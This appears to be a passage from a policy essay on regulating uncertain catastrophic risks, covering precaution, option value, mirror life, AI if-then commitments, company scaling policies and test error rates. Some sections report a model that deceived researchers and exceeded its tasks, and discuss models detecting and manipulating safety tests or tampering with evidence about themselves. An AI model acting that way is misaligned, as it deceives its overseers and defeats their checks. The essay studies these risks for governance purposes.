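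General-purpose AI fails Rawls's second condition because many people care a lot about its possible benefits. Winter and Bullock add that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states kept developing AI, and that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. If either choice could lead to catastrophe, maximin offers little help. This argument is a good reply to a proposal to stop AI altogether, but it is weaker against a narrow measure, such as keeping one model's weights private until somebody has tested the model, because a few months' delay would lose few of the benefits.

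### Expected cost

To find the expected cost of a policy, a government multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds the results.

| | No danger comes | Danger comes with a warning | Danger comes without one | Expected cost if the warning is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Strict rules now | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Prepare and wait | 2 | 27 | 102 | 7 |

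Preparing has the lowest expected cost because the government bears the cost of the rules only if it needs them. But a missed warning adds 75 to the cost. If the government would miss the warning with probability *m*, the expected cost of preparing is 7 + 15*m*, which is higher than that of strict rules once *m* exceeds about 0.53.

The usual complaint about this method is that nobody knows the probability of a new danger. In this example the government needs only a rough idea of it:

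| Chance of missing the warning | Preparing is cheapest if the chance of danger is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% and 52% |
| 25% | 4% and 30% |
| 50% | 5% and 21% |
| 75% | 11% and 16% |

If warnings are reliable, someone who puts the chance of the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both choose preparation, so they can work on the warning instead of arguing about the forecast. Test errors then matter more than the exact odds of the danger. False warnings matter too, because each would lead the government to pay 15 for unnecessary rules.

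The best policy also depends on the size of the harm. If the danger would cost 1,000 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, preparing has an expected cost of 7 + 195*m*, and strict rules are better once the chance of missing the warning exceeds about 4%. Waiting for a warning, a sensible policy for serious harms, is therefore risky for catastrophes. This comparison may still understate the case for caution, because it treats a certain loss of 20 as equal to a one-in-five chance of losing 100. A society may reasonably accept a higher expected cost to avoid a loss from which it could not recover.

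### The value of keeping a choice open

Preparing does well in the example because it lets the government decide later, when it knows more. Economists call the benefit of being able to do this option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out the theory in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody could restore it afterwards and its future value was uncertain.

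Suppose a dam is worth 10 but would flood a valley that, left alone, is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. The valley's average value is 8, so a government comparing averages would build the dam. But suppose it can learn the valley's true value by waiting a year, which reduces the dam's value to 9. Half the time it will keep a valley worth 16, and half the time it will build a dam worth 9. Waiting is therefore worth 12.5 on average, compared with 10 for building now. Henry showed in general that people who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

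The argument holds only if one choice is harder to undo than the other and useful information arrives while there is still time to act on it. If the government learned nothing during the year, it would lose 1 and gain nothing.

Publishing a model's weights is like building the dam, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But rules can become entrenched too, which is half of the evidence dilemma. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of a badly aimed rule. It was meant to regulate home taping in advance, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. If strict rules in the worked example stayed in force after the danger had failed to arrive, and cost another 10, their expected cost would rise from 15 to 23, which is more than the expected cost of doing nothing.

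Benefits can also be lost permanently. If a rule delays a medicine by five years, nobody can compensate the patients who died in the meantime. Rules that only the largest companies can afford may drive out smaller ones, and repealing the rules would not bring them back. Waiting to regulate carries a similar risk, since a dominant company or design may become too entrenched to replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the precautionary principle for AI, as Casper and colleagues note, and want policymakers to avoid commitments based on speculative estimates. The value of keeping options open partly supports their view. A ban that would break up research teams calls for more caution than a reporting duty that a legislature can repeal next year. But a government can also lose options by waiting, because a developer may make an irreversible choice in the meantime.

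### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Economists have used the same ideas to ask how quickly a society should adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether this disaster will happen, but each year without it makes it less likely.

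A sector should switch to the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance that the sector cannot stop using the technology, times the value of everything it would lose as a result. The safest sectors switch first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

In their numerical illustration, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one will ever happen falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

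In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which the model reduces the weight of later years. At the model's rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, while one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times that amount. If the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies wider adoption.

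Private companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. They suggest taxes that vary by sector or, where those are impractical, barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

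Their case for delay depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people discover harms only by using the technology. The model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes it more likely that any harm comes to light before the second. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it also does damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The best level of use in the first period is then:

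| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Full | Full | 78% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 45% | None | Full | None |

At a 35% chance of harm, the expected damage slightly exceeds the benefit, so a government that could learn nothing more about the risk would not allow AI at all. If it can learn from use and reverse adoption, it should allow full use, because it can stop if AI proves harmful. If adoption is irreversible, it should try AI on a limited scale. The government has more reason to wait if it can learn from laboratory tests. When adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 25%, it should wait if the tests have more than a 56% chance of revealing the harm.

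The two models make different assumptions about where evidence comes from, and which assumption is right depends on the danger. Laboratory tests can't show how ten years of AI use will affect students, so schools have to try it. Gans is writing about familiar harms like this, including job losses and misinformation. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an essay for Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. But nobody can run a small experiment with a pandemic. For a catastrophic ghost risk, learning by use means waiting for the first attack, so governments have to rely on laboratory tests and make them as sensitive as possible.

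Gans also finds, in a working paper on regulation, that liability after harm occurs works better than restrictions beforehand in many situations. But liability suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model also fits a ghost risk poorly because it treats every year without a disaster as evidence of safety. That evidence is weak if no existing system could have caused a disaster. Both models concern adoption across an economy, but a single group of criminals with a downloaded AI model may be enough to cause serious harm. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge some of these limits, and add that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

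### Mirror life

Biologists have recently faced a similar decision about a danger that does not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. No one has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA. Other researchers are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. If they succeed, someone could combine the two methods to make a mirror bacterium.

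Some scientists once thought mirror organisms would be safe. *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, proposed that they would not interact with the rest of life and so would be naturally contained, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Church and others who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, published a warning in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that this lack of interaction is what makes the organisms dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to mirror ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could too. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial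 fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

They gave several reasons for stopping before anyone could make a mirror bacterium. Laboratory accidents happen even in the most secure facilities. Researchers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but others could remove that safeguard fairly easily or repeat the work without it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could distribute them across whole ecosystems. The benefits are small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, in other ways.

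Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend banning research that aims to create mirror bacteria, unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would let research on individual mirror molecules continue without new restrictions.

This is a strong precautionary principle, but Sunstein's objection has little force against it because a ban would give up so little. Rawls's conditions for maximin hold reasonably well. Option value also supports a ban, since scientists could still make a mirror bacterium later if the fears proved groundless, but might be unable to eradicate one that had escaped. A ban also has the lower expected cost unless the danger is extremely unlikely. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford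 and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds few reliable early warning signs. The first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. In terms of the worked example, a government that waited would probably miss the warning.

By late 2026 the danger was still distant. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), another RAND publication, repeats the common estimate that scientists might create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating it. A bioethics committee at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium. But the major scientific bodies had not adopted one by February, and campaigners were still calling for one in July.

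Some scientists also doubt the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and he expects mirror organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. Computer simulations, however, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, though Ireland describes the evidence on immunity as less certain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is funding experiments on both questions that do not involve making a mirror bacterium. These experiments are an example of Gans's lab learning, and their results could justify relaxing a ban as well as tightening one.

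A harder dispute concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. It would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that scientists should not draw the line just before the final bad outcome, because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk.

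### Why restraint was easier than in AI

Biologists could give up mirror bacteria and keep nearly everything they wanted. Oehm observes that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. An AI model's useful and dangerous abilities are much harder to separate. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or help a criminal exploit it.

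There was also little money at stake. Nobody had customers for mirror bacteria or investors expecting a return from them. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells. Training just one of the AI models that SB 1047 targeted would have cost at least 25 times as much.

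Few people could have made mirror bacteria, and some of them led the campaign to stop. AI company leaders have also warned about their work, but each can argue that a rival would carry on if their own company stopped. Similar rivalry could still arise in biology. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues warn that a state might come to see mirror life as a controllable weapon, and recommend that the United States promise never to develop it, even if it suspects others are doing so.

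Scientists also warned of the danger at least a decade before it was likely to arrive, when stopping meant giving up something nobody could yet do. AI companies would have to give up products they already sell or expect to sell within months. The dispute over the mirror ribosome is closer to the situation in AI because the ribosome has real uses, and biologists have not resolved that dispute.

Restraint in AI is therefore most likely to succeed with narrow abilities that have few legitimate users, such as detailed help with making a known pathogen. A company can refuse requests for this kind of help and still sell its model's other abilities. If it publishes the model's weights, though, other people can remove the refusals.

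## Thresholds that trigger action

A government that prepares and waits needs to decide in advance what counts as a warning. If officials only start to argue about this after a worrying test result, they may use up the time they had to act. A trigger prevents this by linking a threshold to a measurement and a response. In AI, it usually takes the form of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place before work continues. Even someone who thinks the capability will never arrive can accept such a commitment, because if they are right, it should require little more than some tests.

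### The parts of a trigger

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

| Part of the trigger | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| What testers measure | How well the model can advise an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise |
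| Threshold | With this advice, the attacker has a substantial chance (for instance, over 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
| Safety margin | The response begins when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold |
| Response | Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot ensure this must not release or even store the model |
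| Who decides | The developer, which keeps its board informed |
| Who checks | Outside auditors and, later, regulators |

Nobody can measure this capability directly, because that would mean asking novices to release a real weapon. Testers can give volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, as in the trial with 153 novices, but such trials are slow and expensive. Testers can also have a human expert play a future model and advise volunteers by text message, which shows where in the process advice helps most. Most tests are much simpler, such as written biology questions. A model that fails these is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, though passing doesn't show that it can.

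*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing every threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For a weapons threshold, this might mean guiding an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes, no practical test is left that could show it is harmless, so the developer should assume it may well have the capability and act accordingly.

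The safety margin allows for abilities that the testers failed to bring out, and gives the developer time to build the safeguards. A developer that has already built them can use a smaller margin.

### Where to put the threshold

Karnofsky suggests several conditions for a good threshold. The capability should have a believable route to catastrophe, with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need preparation, since a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as the risk seems plausible. Testers should be able to design a limit eval for the capability, and it should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

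These conditions rule out some serious harms. A model that was very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks could respond to the first incidents by improving fraud detection before the losses became enormous. Karnofsky lists six capabilities, which he presents as educated guesses: helping novices make known weapons, helping states develop more advanced ones, raising a middling state's hackers to the level of the best, finding software flaws much faster, making persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research. He thought the case for the two hacking thresholds was probably weaker than the case for some of the others, but the danger from software flaws arrived within two years.

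Older industries set limits on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers cannot calculate such figures, so they use capability as a stand-in for risk.

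A capability threshold is an imperfect stand-in for danger, because the danger also depends on outside conditions, such as how well companies that sell DNA screen their orders. There can therefore be good reasons to move a threshold, but a company that finds its threshold inconvenient can offer the same reasons.

### Company frameworks

Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stricter safeguards for more capable ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. By March 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

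The early frameworks differed in how firmly they committed a company to act when a model reached a danger threshold. OpenAI's rated each danger low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if the rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if the rating was high or below. Google DeepMind's first version listed dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose the safeguards case by case, so it was closer to a commitment to consider safeguards carefully than to a rule requiring specific ones.

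Anthropic found its safety margin difficult to put into practice. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling took a model to the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and one round had finished three days late. The second version of the policy replaced the sixfold figure with a general duty to estimate how further progress would affect the results. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent rounds had left too little time to improve the tests.

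Another change came in May 2025, when Anthropic first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect and decided that its security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) than from theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because the old standard was wrong or because the company was about to miss it.

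The threshold for AI that automates AI research has moved even more. In early February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, which was then the threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the third version of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, which Anthropic reworded in April and July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

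The numbers make this version clearer than a phrase such as "dramatic acceleration", but imprecise measurements can still leave doubt about whether a threshold has been crossed. For example, METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic fall on both sides of a threshold of two.

### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest models fell short of the biological threshold. It did not have to show that they had crossed it. This put the burden of proof on whoever claimed the models were safe, as the strong precautionary principle does, but the company could still release them with the safeguards in place.

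The safeguards included classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to copy a model's weights. Anthropic (2026) says it managed this at reasonable cost. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how the work depended on many departments with other priorities, and how a public goal made them cooperate. This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does, although it comes from the company and one of the policy's designers.

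The threshold was less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would produce evidence that could convince other companies and governments to act. Instead it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported did not settle the question, and nine months after the decision Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to be crossed early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to convince everyone else.

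Anthropic faced the evidence dilemma as a single company. Doubtful evidence was enough for it to adopt manageable safeguards, but would not have justified a pause that competitors ignored.

### The promise to pause

The first version of the policy appeared to promise a pause. Its safety levels implicitly required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy had an escape clause that at first covered only an extreme emergency. The second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass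 one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to keeping the ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which the old policy would have required for more capable models.

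Under version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, where a pause would hurt the company most.

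Anthropic's main reason is competition. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also says that some of the safeguards it had planned may be impossible for one company to implement alone, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

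Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities in question, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. A severe penalty makes any test less trustworthy when the people who judge the result would bear the penalty. Anthropic responded by reducing the penalty, but the problem is also an argument for giving the decision to someone else.

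Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. The commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

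Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, replies that he never expected one company to pause alone and always saw voluntary policies as a step towards regulation. His 2024 paper partly supports both sides. Its definition of an if-then commitment includes delay where necessary, but it also suggests an escape clause and warns that voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new version but came to view it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. But they think a pause would have been a credible sign that the company believed the danger was serious, and that admitting to unacceptable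 risk in a report while defending a release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting the reports.

Outside checks remain limited, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the company's assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already just as dangerous. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information, though the trust can ask for a review at other times. A yearly outside audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but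 not whether its judgments were right.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it could sustain but gave up the promise that might have stopped its business. A voluntary trigger is therefore most useful for getting a willing company to prepare. It is least reliable when acting on it would give a competitor the lead. Early supporters expected this. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a defence of such policies, held that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

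### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes hold back a model despite competition. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

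These were alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Most company thresholds concern what a model can do, but OpenAI stopped this model because of what it tended to do. Such tendencies matter for loss of control because a model that can work alone for days, though useful, is dangerous if it doesn't stay within its instructions.

The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes withhold a finished product because of a test result, even when competition is intense. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a long delay. The company already had a strong model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Unreliable behaviour also makes an agent harder to sell, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to withhold the model as well as a safety reason. For a decision like this to work as a trigger, a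 company has to set the standard before testing and disclose it to outsiders. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the next model passed because it was better or because the company lowered the standard.

### The European Union's risk tiers

European law partly does this. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that do not sign.

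A company that signs must define "systemic risk tiers" for each danger. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, although the company may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any its model has reached. The company must explain what safeguards it will need at each tier, allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

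The company must also estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but must state its assumptions. This is one of the code's most useful requirements for a ghost risk because it gives officials a rough idea of their lead time. If a company expects to reach the next biological tier in nine to 18 months, officials can compare that with the time needed to train inspectors or strengthen the screening of DNA orders. The dates will often be wrong, as other forecasts have been, but officials can compare them with what happens and ask a company that was badly wrong to explain why.

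The code lets companies define their own tiers, so two companies can set them at different levels, and a company could set its next tier high enough that it won't reach it soon. Unlike under a voluntary framework, the EU's AI Office sees the full document and can challenge it. Whether it does so effectively depends on its staff and expertise.

### How often an alarm is true

Even an honest company with a clear threshold will sometimes get the wrong result. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. Of the 140 models flagged, only 45, or 32%, are dangerous.

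A test may be worth acting on even if two in three of its alarms are false. If the response would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the harm would cost more than about three times as much as the response. Suppose a delay of a few months costs a developer $200 million. Acting on the alarm then makes sense if a dangerous model would do more than about $620 million of damage, which is far below the $10 billion in Karnofsky's conditions. Without the test, the developer would have to delay every model to get the same protection, which would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least 20 times the cost of a delay.

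The value of an alarm also depends on how common dangerous models are:

| Share of models that are dangerous | Alarms that are true | Dangerous models among those that pass | Acting on an alarm pays if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 12 times the cost |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 3.1 times the cost |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | 1.4 times the cost |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 1.1 times the cost |

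As models improve, a larger share of them will be near or above the threshold. Developers can then trust the same test's alarms more and its passes less. If half of all models are dangerous, for example, one in ten of those that pass the test is dangerous.

A second test helps separate real alarms from false ones. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models and fewer than ten of the 95 safe ones, so 81% of the models that fail both tests are dangerous. But a developer that waits for both alarms will miss nearly ten of the 50 dangerous models instead of five. It is therefore sensible to limit access and delay the release after one alarm, and to keep more drastic measures, such as abandoning the model, for models that fail both tests. These figures leave out the risk that people will stop believing the alarms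 after repeated false ones.

Nobody knows the real error rates for tests of dangerous capabilities. To measure them, researchers would need models already known to be dangerous or safe, but for a ghost risk no dangerous models exist yet. The figures can therefore show only how good a test must be.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

A low score may reflect poor testing rather than a model's limits. Developers can reduce this risk by giving skilled staff time to draw out the model's best performance, and by repeating tests as people discover new techniques. The opposite error also occurs when a model passes because its training data included similar questions, but cannot handle new ones.

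A model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it is harder to deal with. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". Suppose this reduced the share of dangerous models that a test catches from 90% to 50%. If 5% of models were dangerous, the number of dangerous models that passed would rise from five to 25 per 1,000 models tested. Few people would notice, because the number of alarms would fall only from 140 to 120. A second test would add little protection, because a model that recognised one might well recognise the other.

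Developers can partly address this problem by making tests look more like ordinary work, studying a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and monitoring its behaviour in real use. They can also design safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to get round them, such as limits on its access to sensitive systems. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, since a model could then tamper with the evidence about itself. A trigger based on a single test score will become less reliable as models improve. Counting incidents in real use as well makes the trigger harder for a model to evade, though some of those warnings may come after the model has started to do harm.

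### Doubt about where the danger lies

Uncertainty about a threshold can also stop people from cooperating. In a 2012 study, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with a game about climate change. Each player in a group of ten had 20 chips, ten worth 10 cents and ten worth €1, and could give any number of them to a common fund. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, a disaster cost every player €15. The players could announce their intentions before they gave.

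Most groups that knew the target reached it. When players knew only that the target was between 100 and 200 chips, groups contributed so little that disaster was certain or nearly certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The incentives explain why. With a known target of 150, a player who expects the others to give 135 chips can prevent the disaster by giving 15, which costs €6 and saves €15. With an unknown target, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the giver and €1.50 to the group. Once players have given their cheap chips, each further one costs €1, so the giver loses money even though the group gains. In a later version of the game, cooperation returned when the range of possible targets was narrow enough.

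Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI developers are in a similar position. They disagree about how much capability is too much and do not know how their competitors would respond to a warning, so each has less reason to hold back. Anthropic's experience fits this account, since its uncertainty about the biological threshold weakened its case for others to act. The comparison with the game has limits, because the players risked small sums in a laboratory and no authority could force them to contribute. Players could also make up for one selfish member by giving more, whereas a single careless developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the others were.

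Better tests would narrow the range within which the danger could lie. Mengesha's proposal deals with uncertainty about other people's behaviour. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating what they would do in specified emergencies and what would make them act. The authority could then spot gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. Those filing plans might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised.

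A binding threshold could do more, because every developer would know that its competitors had to stop at the same point. A regulator can set one without knowing exactly where the danger begins. It can choose a measurable level that is probably below the danger, require the same safeguards from everyone who reaches it, and move the level when the evidence improves. The safeguards will also apply to some harmless models, so such a rule is easiest to defend when the burden is small.

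## Preparing governments without a forecast

A trigger accomplishes little if nobody can carry out the response. When a company reports that a model has crossed a threshold, an official has to check the claim and decide what to do, and needs the legal power to do it. Governments usually build these abilities by predicting which dangers are likely and preparing for them. Some planners recommend building abilities that would help in many possible futures, which remain useful if the forecast is wrong.

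### Why risk registers leave ghost risks out

A risk register is a government's list of possible emergencies, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials estimate the chance that a reasonable worst-case scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* converts this chance into a score from 1 to 5, with 5 for anything above 25%.

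A ghost risk fits this system badly. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the British assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The paper's sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, and the two-year horizon has probably lengthened since. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, Lord Clement-Jones complained that ministers would not commit to looking more than five years ahead (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

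An assessment's time horizon matters more than its likelihood floor. The experts' estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic, 0.3%, was 300 times the floor. But a two-year assessment would leave out a danger that cannot occur for two years and then has a 10% chance of occurring each year. Over five years, the chance of it occurring is 27%, enough for the highest score.

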